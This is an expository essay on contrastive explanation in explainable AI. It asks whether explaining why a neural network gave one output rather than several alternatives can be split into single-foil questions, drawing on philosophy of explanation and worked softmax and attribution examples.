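# Explaining why a neural network gave one output rather than several others: can the question be split into single contrasts?

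## What it means to ask why a network gave one output rather than others

A contrastive explanation of a neural network's output gives the reason the network produced that output rather than a different one. For example, someone may want to know what in a photograph led the network to label it "cat" rather than "dog", and the answer can differ from the answer to "why cat?". Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people, borrowed this form of question from philosophy and social science. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed work in those fields and concluded that people seek explanations with some alternative in mind.

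Many methods compare the actual output with exactly one alternative, but networks usually choose among far more. The standard version of ImageNet, a collection of photographs researchers use to test image classifiers, has 1,000 classes, and a language model picks each word or word fragment from a list of tens of thousands. A person can therefore ask why the network gave "cat" rather than "dog", "fox" or any other class. They can also ask why the network called this picture a cat and a very similar picture a dog, where the picture varies as well as the label. The problem is whether answering a set of simpler questions, each with a single alternative, would fully answer the original question.

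### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each possible output. This number is the output's logit, a raw score that can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and then divides each result by the sum of them all, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

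$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of output *i* and $p_i$ is its probability. For example, an invented classifier with three labels gives a picture the logits 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for fox. Raising *e* to each logit gives about 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which sum to about 28.47. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, which add up to more than 1 only because of rounding.

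A language model does the same thing one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The model assigns a logit to every token in its vocabulary, softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the system either emits the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. If the system draws at random, the emitted token may not have the highest logit, and chance is part of the explanation for why it was emitted.

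Cat's logit exceeds dog's by 1 and fox's by 3. The softmax denominator cancels in the ratio of two probabilities, so these gaps make cat $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as probable as dog, and $e^3$, or about 20, times as probable as fox. Adding or removing other labels doesn't change these ratios, but it does change the probability of cat, which would rise from 0.71 to 0.73 if fox were removed. A single logit doesn't determine a probability, since adding 10 to all three logits leaves every probability unchanged.

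### Why an explanation of "cat" may fail to discriminate

Suppose that the three logits come from two features of the picture, a collar and a short muzzle, whose effects simply add up.

| Feature | Cat | Dog | Fox | Gap, cat over dog | Gap, cat over fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collar | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Short muzzle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Each column is an attribution, a list of numbers for how much each feature contributed to a chosen quantity. Going by the first column, the collar is the main reason for "cat", contributing two thirds of the logit. The collar separates cat from fox, but not from dog, which it supports just as much.

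Real networks show the same pattern. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) gives an early example, using a picture of a zebra and an African elephant. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output's score back through the layers to the pixels, produced the same heat map for "zebra" as for "African elephant", highlighting both animals each time. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, argued more generally that features important for one class may also be important for others, and proposed class-contrastive back-propagation to address this.

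Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments of Wang and Wang. They took a random sample of pictures in which the second most probable class had a probability above 0.1, and found that the ordinary heat maps for the top two classes differed mostly in intensity. They also measured how much the highlighted features matter for the choice between the two. In the original pictures, the top class had on average 0.712 of the two classes' combined probability. When they kept only the features that an ordinary method marked as favourable to the top class and blurred the rest, this share fell to 0.695 with linear approximation and rose to 0.747 with GradCAM. Features chosen by the contrastive versions of these methods raised it to 0.789 and 0.858. Most of what the ordinary methods picked out as supporting the top class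 therefore did little to favour it over the second.

A more recent experiment separates the two effects. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) broke a network's internal representation of beagle pictures into ten recurring visual patterns, or concepts, and scored how each one moves the beagle logit and the logit of a rival breed. Against the English foxhound, which the network often confuses with the beagle, several important concepts raised both logits, so their effects on the difference between the logits partly cancelled. One of the ten concepts shifted that difference toward the foxhound. Against the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with the beagle less often, the same concepts shifted the difference more clearly toward the beagle. Visser and colleagues caution against relying on the exact size of these scores, because rebuilding the network's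 representation from ten concepts loses information, but they place more trust in the scores' ranking and direction.

An ordinary explanation can be accurate in all these cases and still not answer someone who wanted to know why the network gave its output rather than "foxhound", because it addresses a question with no named alternative.

### Fact, foil and contrast class

Philosophers had worked out this dependence on alternatives well before anyone applied it to networks. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, credits the point to unpublished work by Bengt Hansson and illustrates it with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?". With stress on "Adam", the question is why Adam, and not somebody else, ate it. With stress on "apple", it is why he ate the apple and not another fruit in the garden, and with stress on "eat", it is why he ate the apple instead of, say, handing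 it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the question about eating but a bad answer to the one about the fruit.

We call what happened the fact and each alternative that did not happen a foil. Together they make up the contrast class. For the invented classifier, the fact is "cat" and the foils are "dog" and "fox". The gap for a foil is the fact's logit minus that foil's logit.

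Van Fraassen then gives why-questions a formal shape. A why-question is a triple

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

in which $P_k$ is the topic, the proposition that the questioner wants explained, $X = \{P_1, \ldots, P_k, \ldots\}$ is the contrast class with the topic among its members, and *R* is the relevance relation, which fixes what kind of reason will do. His illustration of *R* is the circulation of the blood. One may explain it by the pumping of the heart or by the need to bring oxygen to the tissues, depending on whether the questioner wants a mechanism or a function. With a network the questioner may want features of the picture, parts of the network's internal machinery, or examples in the training data, and these make for different questions even where fact and foils stay the same.

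In this scheme, a why-question presupposes that its topic is true, that every other member of the contrast class *X* is false, and that at least one proposition bearing the relation *R* to the topic and *X* is true. A direct answer asserts the first two claims and one such proposition, *A*. "Why cat rather than dog?" does not arise for a picture that the network labelled "dog", because the question's topic is false.

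Two details of the definition affect whether the question can be split. First, *X* can have more than two members, and van Fraassen's own examples include the colour of a flame among all the colours it might have had. Several foils are the normal case here, and a single foil is the special case in which *X* is a pair. Much of the work on networks instead treats "why P rather than Q?" as the basic form and several foils as a complication. Second, *R* connects *A* to the topic and the contrast class together. Van Fraassen insists that we can ask what is relevant to a topic only with respect to a given class. A reason that is relevant when the class is cat and dog may therefore cease to be relevant when fox is added, so his formalism alone does not guarantee that a question about three outputs breaks down into questions about pairs.

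### Several foils, or several things contrasted

A question with several contrasts can be multi-foil or multi-position. A multi-foil question varies only the output and contrasts it with two or more alternatives, or foils, as in "Why cat rather than dog or fox?" A multi-position question varies more than one thing. Asking why a network labeled the first picture a cat and the second a dog contrasts inputs as well as outputs, and asking why one network output "cat" where another output "dog" contrasts models as well as outputs.

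Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, drew a closely related distinction. He uses a stock example, "Why did Smith, rather than Jones, get paresis?", paresis being a disease that develops in a few people with untreated syphilis. Gijsbers argues that this question, though it looks just like the one about Adam and the apple, contains two explanatory tasks. One is to explain why Smith got the disease instead of staying free of it, and the other is to explain why Jones stayed free of it instead of getting it. He calls this a contrast of parallels. The two parts have contrast classes of the same form, a different member of the class came true in each, and the same generalisation, here one that links paresis to syphilis, explains both. One has to apply that generalisation twice, once to each man, whereas a single application of a generalisation about hungry people is enough to explain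 why Adam ate the apple rather than throwing it away.

He tells the two apart by asking whether the alternatives exclude each other. Smith and Jones could both have fallen ill, but Adam could not both eat the apple and throw it away. The wording doesn't settle which kind a question is. "Why did Jones, rather than Smith, win first prize?" has the same grammar as the question about paresis, but it has an ordinary contrast class because only one person can win. In one of van Fraassen's own examples, a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis, and the contrast class is her sons. All the brothers could have had it, so the test groups this example with the question about paresis instead.

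The test carries over to networks fairly well. An ordinary classifier gives each picture one top label, so its possible outputs for that picture exclude each other and form a contrast class, though two different pictures can both be labelled "cat". Some classifiers can assign several labels at once, with a separate yes-or-no probability for each. If one of these finds both a cat and a dog in a picture, asking why it gave one label rather than the other falsely presupposes that it gave only one. *Why this and not that?* (2025), which works in formal logic, starts from a multi-position question, in which two seemingly similar entities have different properties, as when one animal is a cat and the other a dog, and the task is to find the difference that accounts for this.

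### One answer for each foil, or one for all of them

A question with several foils for the same output can still be read in two ways, and English does not mark which one the speaker means. On the separate reading, "why cat rather than dog or fox?" needs one answer for each foil, and the answers may differ. The output might be cat rather than dog because of the short muzzle, and cat rather than fox mainly because of the collar. On the joint reading, the question needs a single answer that covers all the foils together. Here that could be the short muzzle, the only feature that counts against both dog and fox.

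Answers on the separate reading can be highly repetitive. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) took a picture of a bull mastiff and computed a contrastive heat map for each of the 999 other ImageNet classes. For most of them, including golf ball and minibus, the map highlighted the dog's face. It highlighted the snout only for look-alikes such as the boxer. In other cases the answer depends more on the foil. The researchers also tested a network that rates image quality from 0 to 1, which gave a distorted picture of a lighthouse 0.58. To explain why the score was 0.58 rather than 0.75, their method highlighted distortion in the lighthouse itself. To explain why it was not 1, the method also highlighted the cliff and parts of the sky. The researchers interpreted the maps by eye, so this evidence illustrates the range of possible answers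 better than it measures how often they differ.

Van Fraassen's account of what makes an answer good illustrates the joint reading. He suggests that a good answer shifts probability to favour the topic against the rest of the contrast class. The topic's lowest odds against any alternative should go up, and the number of alternatives that share those lowest odds should go down. In his example there are 1,000 possible events. Before the answer, ten of them, including the topic, have a probability of 0.099 each, and the other 990 have about 0.00001 each. After the answer, the topic has a probability of 0.090 and each of the 999 alternatives has about 0.001. Van Fraassen counts this as strong favouring because the topic is now much more probable than every alternative, even though its own probability has fallen slightly.

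If we split that case into pairs, the topic's odds rise from 1 to about 99 against each of its nine close rivals, but fall from about 9,800 to about 99 against each of the other 990 alternatives. So the answer that does so well on the joint question counts against the topic in 990 of the 999 single comparisons. The example depends entirely on van Fraassen's first criterion, because the number of alternatives at the lowest odds also goes up, from 9 to 999. Van Fraassen was less confident in this part of his theory than in the formal question, and he declined to give an exact measure of favouring. Still, the case shows that a sensible standard can give different results when applied to all the foils jointly and to each one separately.

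### Three tests for a split

Reducing a question that has several contrasts means replacing it with single-contrast questions whose answers carry the same content. "The same content" can be defined more or less strictly. Van Fraassen's remarks on questions in general offer a starting point. He says that one question contains another if every complete answer to the first is also a complete answer to the second. He pairs this with C. L. Hamblin's thesis that a question can be identified by its answers, which he accepts only tentatively. The three tests below extend that idea, from the strictest to the most lenient. They were devised for this problem and are not presented as standard in the literature.

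1. The original question and the set of single-contrast questions have the same adequate answers.
2. One can compute an answer to the original question from one answer to each single-contrast question.
3. One can compute it from those answers together with some further information, which one has to state.

If a question with several foils is read as separate questions, one per foil, it passes the first test trivially, because its answer is the list of answers to those questions. The tests are more informative when the question is read jointly.

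Suppose the joint question is about cat's average lead over the other two labels, which is 2, the mean of the gaps 1 and 3. The single answers are the last two columns of the table above. Averaging them feature by feature gives 1 for the collar and 1 for the short muzzle, so the joint answer follows from the single ones and the second test is met. The first test is not met, because someone who knows only that each feature contributes 1 to the average lead cannot tell that the collar contributes nothing to cat's lead over dog.

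Whether the reduction passes the second test or the third can depend on the form of the single answers. Suppose they are given as percentages. The short muzzle accounts for 100 per cent of the gap to dog and 33 per cent of the gap to fox, while the collar accounts for 0 and 67 per cent. Averaging these gives the muzzle 67 per cent and the collar 33 per cent, but the correct share of the average lead is 50 per cent for each. Calculating the correct shares also requires the sizes of the two gaps. If these are included, the reduction passes the third test.

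The joint question is harder to reduce to single contrasts when explanations name a feature without attaching a number. Here, a feature counts as an adequate answer to a single-contrast question if it widens the gap to that foil, and to the joint question if it widens both gaps. Someone may correctly answer "the short muzzle" when asked why the output was cat rather than dog, and "the collar" when asked why it was cat rather than fox. Both single questions then have adequate answers, but the joint question has none yet, because the collar does not count against dog and we can't tell from the two answers that the muzzle also counts against fox. The reduction therefore fails the first two tests. It passes the third once we add the muzzle's contribution to the gap between cat and fox.

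The third test has to limit the further information allowed, because anyone given the whole network could compute every answer from it without using the answers to the single contrasts. A pass is therefore more meaningful when less information is added. In one of the cases above, the addition is two gap sizes, and in the other it is a single entry of the table.

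## Can a "rather than" question be split into separate why-questions?

Philosophers have mostly argued about whether even "why P rather than Q?", which has only one foil, is really two ordinary why-questions with no contrast in them. This is a more radical split than dividing a question with several foils into questions with one foil each. Dennis Temple (1988) and John Carroll (1997, 1999) held that "why P rather than Q?" is just "why P?" together with "why not Q?", a view Gijsbers calls the conjunctive theory. On this view, something answers the contrastive question if and only if it answers both of the others.

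If the theory is right, a question with several foils can be split into single contrasts without loss. "Why cat rather than dog?" becomes "why cat?" and "why not dog?", and "why cat rather than fox?" becomes "why cat?" and "why not fox?". The theory, extended in the obvious way, splits "why cat rather than dog or fox?" into the same three questions, "why cat?", "why not dog?" and "why not fox?". The multi-foil question and the two single-contrast questions would then have the same adequate answers, so the reduction would pass even the strictest test.

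### Jumpers rather than Candide

Peter Lipton objected that a contrast is sometimes easier to explain than the fact alone. In his example, he went to the theatre and saw *Jumpers*, a contemporary play, when he could have seen *Candide*. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but it may not explain why he saw *Jumpers*, because it gives no reason for going out at all. If "why *Jumpers*?" were half of the contrastive question, any answer to the whole question would have to answer that half too. His preference seems to answer the whole question without doing so.

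Carroll accepted that the preference explains the contrast, but replied that it would be implausible to deny that it also explains why Lipton went to *Jumpers*. Gijsbers rejects this reply, arguing that a preference only ranks options. A man may hate contemporary plays and loathe older ones even more. His ranking explains why he went to *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but friends who know that he hates the theatre would find it a bizarre explanation of why he went to *Jumpers*, and would still want to know why he went to a play.

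A feature of a picture can work in the same way. Suppose a classifier is given a photo of an animal taken at night, and the darkness counts slightly against "cat", heavily against "dog" and not at all against "fox".

| Feature | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except darkness | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Darkness | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | −2 | 1 |

Darkness widens cat's gap over dog from 2 to 4, so it is a reason for "cat" rather than "dog". It also lowers cat's probability from 0.79 to 0.72. On Carroll's view, darkness must also count as a reason for "cat", even though it made that output less likely. His reply is more plausible for a feature that only lowers the foil's logit. If darkness lowered dog's logit by 3 and left cat's alone, cat's probability would rise to 0.88, and it would be natural to cite darkness in explaining "cat" as well. But the conjunctive theory has to hold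 in every case, so a single feature that widens the gap while making "cat" less likely refutes it.

### Kate rather than Frank

Lipton's other objection is that a contrast is sometimes harder to explain than the fact alone. An explanation of why Kate rather than Frank won an essay prize must show that her essay was better than his, not just that it was good. Similarly, being in the mood for a philosophical play doesn't explain why Lipton chose *Jumpers* over *Candide*, since both are philosophical.

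The conjunctive theory demands an answer to "why not Frank?" as well as "why Kate?", but this does not account for the extra difficulty of the "rather than" question. Shan argues in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* that when only one of two people can win, "Kate won and Frank did not" is logically equivalent to "Kate won", so the second half adds nothing to explain. Shan's own example is the American presidential election of 2016. We may accept that Donald Trump became president because he won most of the electoral votes, but this will not satisfy someone who asks why he rather than Hillary Clinton became president. That person wants to know why he, and not she, won those votes.

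Gijsbers thinks that Lipton has misdescribed these cases. If Frank may also have written a good essay, then Kate's good essay does not explain why she won the prize, whether or not the question mentions Frank. The complaint "yes, but Frank wrote a good essay as well" shows that the first explanation failed, and is not a request for a further one. Shan's example seems different. Two candidates cannot both win most of the electoral votes, so the answer does rule Clinton out, and a questioner who is still dissatisfied is asking for an explanation one step further back. That is a reasonable request, but it does not show that the contrast was harder to explain than the fact.

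Gijsbers also accounts for why contrasts can seem harder to explain by distinguishing between explaining something and giving information relevant to its explanation. The fact that *Jumpers* is philosophical is relevant if the alternatives include everything else Lipton might have done that evening, but irrelevant if the only alternative is another philosophical play. With more alternatives, more information becomes relevant, but a full explanation becomes harder to give. In the earlier example, the collar is irrelevant to "why cat rather than dog?" but becomes relevant when "fox" is added as an alternative, which also gives the explanation another label to rule out.

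### What a question lets us take for granted

Lipton's first objection is therefore stronger than his second. Gijsbers attributes its strength to what the answerer may assume in each case. Someone who asks "why *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*?" lets Lipton use "I went to *Jumpers* or *Candide*" as a premise without explaining it. The plain question "why *Jumpers*?" also implies that he went to one of the two, but he can't use that fact in his answer unless he explains it.

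A defender of the conjunctive theory could add the licence, so that the contrastive question becomes "why P?" and "why not Q?", plus permission to use "P or Q". Gijsbers objects that the theory was supposed to build contrastive questions out of non-contrastive ones, and that it doesn't explain where the permission comes from. He also argues that once we take "P or Q" for granted, explaining P already explains why Q did not happen, since the two exclude each other. There is then only one explanation to give, so calling it a conjunction is at best unnecessary. He considers this decisive.

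It is decisive against the conjunction, but less so against the wider hope of doing without contrasts. Shan describes two other proposals. In one, from 1987, David-Hillel Ruben suggested that we explain P rather than Q by explaining why P happened and why P's happening eclipsed, or roughly prevented, Q's. Shan objects that one person's illness doesn't prevent another's, so the proposal fails for Smith and Jones. This objection doesn't apply to the labels in an ordinary classifier, which do exclude each other. But they always do so for the same reason, which is that only one label can have the highest score. Without this constant part, Ruben's proposal leaves us with "why cat?", and the darkness example counts against it as much as against the conjunctive theory.

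Christopher Hitchcock's 1999 proposal does better. It holds that to explain P rather than Q is to explain P given that either P or Q, which builds the licence into the question as background. Shan finds this the most promising of the three proposals, but doubts that a question with such a background is still non-contrastive. The licence also changes how much there is to explain. For the classifier with logits 3, 2 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, taking "cat or dog" for granted rules out fox and raises cat's probability only from 0.71 to 0.73, while taking "cat or fox" for granted raises it to 0.95.

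### Adding a foil never makes a question easier

Gijsbers turns the licence into a rule for comparing questions. Take two contrastive questions, one with fact P and foil Q, the other with fact P′ and foil Q′. The first is no harder to answer than the second exactly when

$$P' \rightarrow P \quad \text{and} \quad Q \rightarrow Q'$$

where the arrow means "implies". A question can only become easier, or stay as it was, when its fact becomes less specific or its foil more specific. Suppose we can explain why someone went to *Candide* rather than reading a book. We can then explain why they went to a play rather than reading a book, because the fact has become less specific. Likewise, an explanation of why someone went to *Jumpers* rather than reading a book also covers why they did not spend the evening rereading *Gravity's Rainbow*. In these examples "no harder" has a narrow sense: any explanation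 that answers the harder question automatically answers the easier one.

We can apply the rule to several foils by treating "dog or fox" as one proposition. "Dog" implies "dog or fox", so "why cat rather than dog?" is at least as easy to answer as "why cat rather than dog or fox?". Adding a foil makes the foil proposition less specific, so it never makes the question easier. The limit is "why cat rather than not cat?", where the answerer can assume only the logical truth "cat or not cat". For a classifier that always outputs exactly one label, that question is the same as "why cat rather than any other label?".

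The converse does not hold, because "dog or fox" does not imply "dog", and an answer that rules out dog may not rule out fox. The rule also assumes that an explanation settles which alternative came true. It can fail when support is measured numerically, as van Fraassen's example of a thousand events suggests.

### What changes when we split the foils

When we ask the multi-foil question "why cat rather than dog or fox?", we take "cat, dog or fox" for granted. If we split it, we assume "cat or dog" in one question and "cat or fox" in the other. Each of these assumptions is stronger than the original. Together they imply "cat", because the output cannot be both "dog" and "fox", so using both at once would leave nothing to explain. We therefore have to keep each assumption inside its own question, and check that the answers still work when we assume only "cat, dog or fox".

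A "rather than" question can often be split into separate why-questions. Suppose a network never outputs "dog" for a picture with a short muzzle and never outputs "fox" for a picture with a collar. If a picture has both, the short muzzle explains why the output was "cat" rather than "dog", and the collar explains why it was "cat" rather than "fox". Together, the two features leave only "cat", if we assume only that the output is one of these three.

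Any reason that completely settles the contrast between "cat" and "dog" excludes "dog" by itself. Suppose that a reason, together with "cat or dog", implies "cat". If the reason were compatible with the output "dog", there could be a case in which the reason holds and the output is "dog". "Cat or dog" would also be true in that case, so together they would imply "cat", which contradicts the output. The reason therefore excludes "dog" even when "fox" is also a possible output. If an explanation only has to exclude the foils, an answer to the multi-foil question is exactly an answer to both single-contrast questions, and the reduction passes the first test.

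The change of assumption does matter if an explanation only has to make the fact it explains more probable than not. Suppose cat has a probability of 0.4, and dog and fox have 0.3 each. Given either "cat or dog" or "cat or fox", cat's probability is 0.4 divided by 0.7, or about 0.57. An explanation that produces these probabilities meets the standard for both single-contrast questions but not for the multi-foil question, where cat's probability is only 0.4.

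The outputs left out of a contrast also matter for explanations that describe what would have happened otherwise. In the earlier picture, the collar contributes 2 to cat, 2 to dog and nothing to fox. Suppose a long muzzle would have added nothing to cat, 1 to dog and 4 to fox, making the logits 2, 3 and 4. If we look only at cat and dog, we can correctly say that with a long muzzle "dog" would have beaten "cat". But this answer to the single-contrast question is misleading as a prediction of the network's output, which would have been "fox", the label with the highest logit of the three.

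A further complication arises if we expect explanations to leave out what is irrelevant. Gijsbers discusses a well-known example of an explanation ruined by an irrelevant detail: John Jones did not become pregnant because he is male and took birth control pills. Extra detail does not always harm an explanation, and Gijsbers proposes that it does so exactly when it suggests a contrast that makes no difference. Mentioning the pills suggests that Jones might have become pregnant without them.

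By Gijsbers's own standard, the joint answer "because of the short muzzle and the collar" is a bad explanation for someone who asked only "why cat rather than dog?". The collar suggests a contrast between animals with and without collars, which does not distinguish cat from dog. Yet by his rule of difficulty, an answer to the multi-foil question should automatically answer the single-contrast one. The two claims are consistent only if we may first remove the part about fox. That requires knowing which feature counts against which foil, and we cannot learn this from the joint answer. Going from the single answers to the joint one is safe, because the muzzle and the collar are both relevant to the larger question. On this stricter view of explanation, the reduction therefore passes the second test but fails the first.

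In his wider theory, Gijsbers argues that the reason has a contrast in it just as the fact does, so a full explanation has the form "A rather than B, because C rather than D". The output might be "cat" rather than "dog" because the muzzle is short rather than long, and "cat" rather than "fox" because it is short rather than narrow. On this view, a combined answer has to keep both comparisons, because each explanation compares the picture with a different one, and giving only "short muzzle" for both foils would make the two reasons look like one.

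### How contrasts combine in knowledge

Philosophers of knowledge have worked out the rules for combining contrasts more fully. In *Closure, Contrast, and Answer*, Schaffer (2007) assumes that knowledge is contrastive, meaning that a person knows that *p* rather than *q*, not simply that *p*. The person's evidence for this rules out the possibilities in which *q* is true. Schaffer arrives at four rules for what else such a person is in a position to know, using examples from a murder inquiry.

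| Rule | What the detective knows about the murderer | What the detective is then in a position to know |
|---|---|---|
| Contract-q | Scarlet rather than Peacock or Mustard | Scarlet rather than Peacock |
| Union-q | Scarlet rather than Peacock, and Scarlet rather than Mustard | Scarlet rather than Peacock or Mustard |
| Expand-p | Scarlet rather than Mustard | Scarlet or Peacock, rather than Mustard |
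| Intersect-p | Scarlet or Peacock rather than Mustard, and Scarlet or Green rather than Mustard | Scarlet rather than Mustard |

Contract-q makes the foil more specific and Expand-p makes the fact less specific, so both match Gijsbers's rule of difficulty. Schaffer adds that the contracted foil must not be empty and that the expanded fact must not overlap with the foil. A reduction to single contrasts also needs Union-q, which has no counterpart in Gijsbers's rule because that rule compares two questions but does not combine their answers. Together, Contract-q and Union-q imply that someone can eliminate all the foils together if and only if they can eliminate each one.

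Schaffer has no rule for replacing one foil with another. The philosopher G. E. Moore can know by looking that he has hands rather than stumps, but not that he has hands rather than images of hands fed to a brain in a vat, because hands and such images would look the same to him. Similarly, a detective has to rule out each suspect separately or find one piece of evidence that rules out several.

These rules apply only partly to explanation. If Peacock and Mustard were both seen elsewhere, we can know that Scarlet committed the murder rather than either of them, but their alibis do not explain why Scarlet did it. Similarly, someone who reads the label "cat" on a screen can eliminate "dog" and "fox" without being able to explain anything about the network. The reasons that eliminate the foils must also be of the kind the questioner wants, which van Fraassen's relevance relation specifies.

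A footnote in Schaffer's paper points to a second difference. He notes that a question that lists its foils separately contains more information than one that joins them into a single "or", but that this extra information doesn't matter for knowledge, because the person must eliminate every alternative however we divide them up. It can matter for explanation, though. In the collar case, we can't recover a good answer to "why cat rather than dog?" from the joint answer without knowing which reason belongs to which foil.

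### Does every explanation have a contrast?

Some philosophers deny that every explanation involves a contrast. The usual argument that they all do starts from ambiguous questions like the one about Adam and the apple. Contrastivists conclude that we cannot answer such a question until we know the foil. Gijsbers proposed in 2011 that when there is no obvious foil, we read "why P?" as "why P rather than not P?", so that one theory covers every case.

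Pincock (2018), in *Explanatory Relevance and Contrastive Explanation*, also takes the contrastivist view that explanations always have contrasts as their objects, and he adds that these contrasts come in types. Philosophers who accept many kinds of explanatory relevance usually hold that context determines which kind applies. Pincock wants to keep the many kinds but reduce the role of context, and he illustrates this with the rival explanations of honeycomb structure from natural theology and natural selection. If he is right, two single-contrast questions might be worded alike and still differ in type, so we would have to check their types before combining their answers.

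Against contrastivism, Paul Humphreys and Paul Markwick argued that someone may simply want to know why a piece of copper burned green, without wondering why it did not burn red. Shan agrees that adding "rather than not green" to rescue contrastivism is ad hoc. He also reports Michael Strevens's argument that explaining why P rather than not-P requires explaining why not-P failed to occur, while answering the plain question "why P?" does not. This argument is weak in the simplified form Shan gives, because for not-P to fail to occur is just for P to occur, so explaining one is explaining the other. The charge of being ad hoc is harder to answer, because a foil that rules nothing out as background adds nothing to the question.

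By 2018 Gijsbers had come to regard the dispute as verbal. According to Shan, he holds that a contrastive explanation is part of a full, non-contrastive explanation, which covers every possible contrast. This view gives some support to reducing large questions to small ones, but it assumes that single contrasts fit together into a whole, and the examples with probabilities and long muzzles show that for some kinds of explanation they do not. Shan objects instead that non-contrastive explanations do not exist in practice, since Gijsbers concedes that nobody ever gives a full explanation. Ordinary contrastive explanations also involve further contrasts in their reasons, and Shan doubts that the distinction between contrastive and non-contrastive explanations is still worth drawing.

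Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, uses machine learning to argue that some explanations have no contrast. When a system makes a decision about a person, that person may ask "why did I get this prediction?". If the system is simple enough, such as a linear formula with few variables, we can answer in full by describing it. The person may also ask which input led to the prediction. Räz counts this as a request for a partial explanation, although he admits that it is not a why-question and does not fit his own working definition of an explanation.

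A contrastivist can fairly reply to the case of the formula with Räz's own point that a complete description of the system's behaviour implies the answer to every question about what it would have done with other inputs. The description is therefore useful whether or not the person asking has a contrast in mind, so its existence does not settle whether the original question had a foil. It also does not help reduce the question to single contrasts, because anyone who has the complete description does not need the separate answers.

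Räz makes a more practical point that does not depend on who is right about foils. A contrast makes a question easier to answer by narrowing the range of acceptable answers, but it may exclude what most needs explaining. If we ask which change to a person's data would have flipped the decision, we take the system as given, when the better question may be why anyone used that system. Someone who splits "why cat rather than dog or fox?" into two questions gets a reason for each foil, but neither answer explains why the choice was among those three labels or whether the network should have had a label for other animals.

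## Merging several alternatives into one

Merging the foils also reduces the question to a single contrast. "Why cat rather than dog or fox?" then has one fact, "cat", and one compound foil, "dog or fox", which would have been true if the network had given either label. The widest compound foil is "anything else". *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) says that most explanation methods name no alternative and implicitly use "anything else" as the foil.

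A merged question has the form of a single-contrast question, but we still need to know how its answer relates to the separate answers about dog and fox.

### The joint log-odds

We can measure the merged contrast by its joint log-odds, the natural logarithm of the fact's probability divided by the summed probability of the foils. Let *p* be the fact's probability, $q_1, \ldots, q_m$ the probabilities of the *m* foils, and $d_i$ the gap between the fact's logit and that of foil *i*. Since the gap fixes the ratio of two probabilities, $q_i/p = e^{-d_i}$, and therefore

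$$L = \log \frac{p}{q_1 + \cdots + q_m} = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{-d_i}$$

In the running example, cat leads dog by 1 and fox by 3. Dog and fox together are therefore $e^{-1} + e^{-3}$, or about 0.42, times as probable as cat, which gives cat a joint log-odds of 0.87. Cat is about 2.4 times as probable as dog and fox together, compared with 2.7 times as probable as dog alone.

The single gaps therefore determine the size of the joint contrast, so the reduction passes the second test without any further information. It fails the first test because different gaps can give the same total. If cat led both dog and fox by about 1.57, the joint log-odds would again be 0.87, so we can't tell from this number alone whether cat has one close rival or two moderately close ones.

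If the compound foil is "anything else", the foils' probabilities add up to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of cat, so the joint log-odds depends only on $p$. "Why cat rather than anything else?" then amounts to asking why cat's probability is as high as it is. The answer may not explain why the network gave cat rather than dog, which is also the problem with explanations that name no foil.

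### How far the runner-up can stand in for the rest

People often simplify a question with many foils by comparing the fact only with the runner-up, the foil with the smallest gap. The formula shows how much this can leave out. Every term in the sum is positive and the runner-up's is the largest, so the sum is at least as large as that term and at most *m* times as large. Taking the negative logarithm gives

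$$d_{\min} - \log m \;\le\; L \;\le\; d_{\min}$$

With two foils, log *m* is about 0.69. Since the runner-up's gap is 1, the joint log-odds must be between 0.31 and 1, and the actual value of 0.87 is near the top of that range. With ten foils, the range is still only 2.3 wide.

The guarantee is much weaker for a language model. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token has 99,999 foils, so log *m* is about 11.5. If a token's log-odds against the runner-up are 2, its log-odds against all the other tokens combined could be anywhere from −9.5 to 2, and its probability anywhere from less than 0.0001 to 0.88.

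The lower end requires every foil to tie with the runner-up, but the contrast with the runner-up can also mislead in less extreme cases. Suppose the other 99,998 tokens each trail the chosen token by 10, so that each is about 22,000 times less probable. Together they contribute 4.54 to the sum, while the runner-up contributes 0.14. The joint log-odds is then −1.54, and the chosen token's probability is only 0.18. Most of the probability is spread across tokens that are unlikely to be named as foils.

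In van Fraassen's example of a thousand events, the two measures move in opposite directions. The topic's joint log-odds against all the merged foils fall slightly, from −2.21 to −2.31, while its gap over its closest rival rises from 0 to about 4.6.

We can fix the problem with the size of the contrast by listing the gaps for a few leading foils and also reporting the summed probability of all the others, which we can calculate from the softmax output. The third test allows this kind of reduction, and we need only one extra number.

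### When a feature matters to one contrast but not another

Knowing how large a contrast is doesn't tell us which features explain it. For that we need a test of relevance, and Christopher Hitchcock's proposal about taking "P or Q" for granted supplies one. Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, was arguing against philosophers who accept that we can explain a chance outcome but deny that we can explain why it occurred rather than some other outcome. On his test, a factor *X* is relevant to "why P rather than Q?" if

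$$P(\mathrm{P} \mid X, \ \mathrm{P\ or\ Q}) \neq P(\mathrm{P} \mid \mathrm{P\ or\ Q})$$

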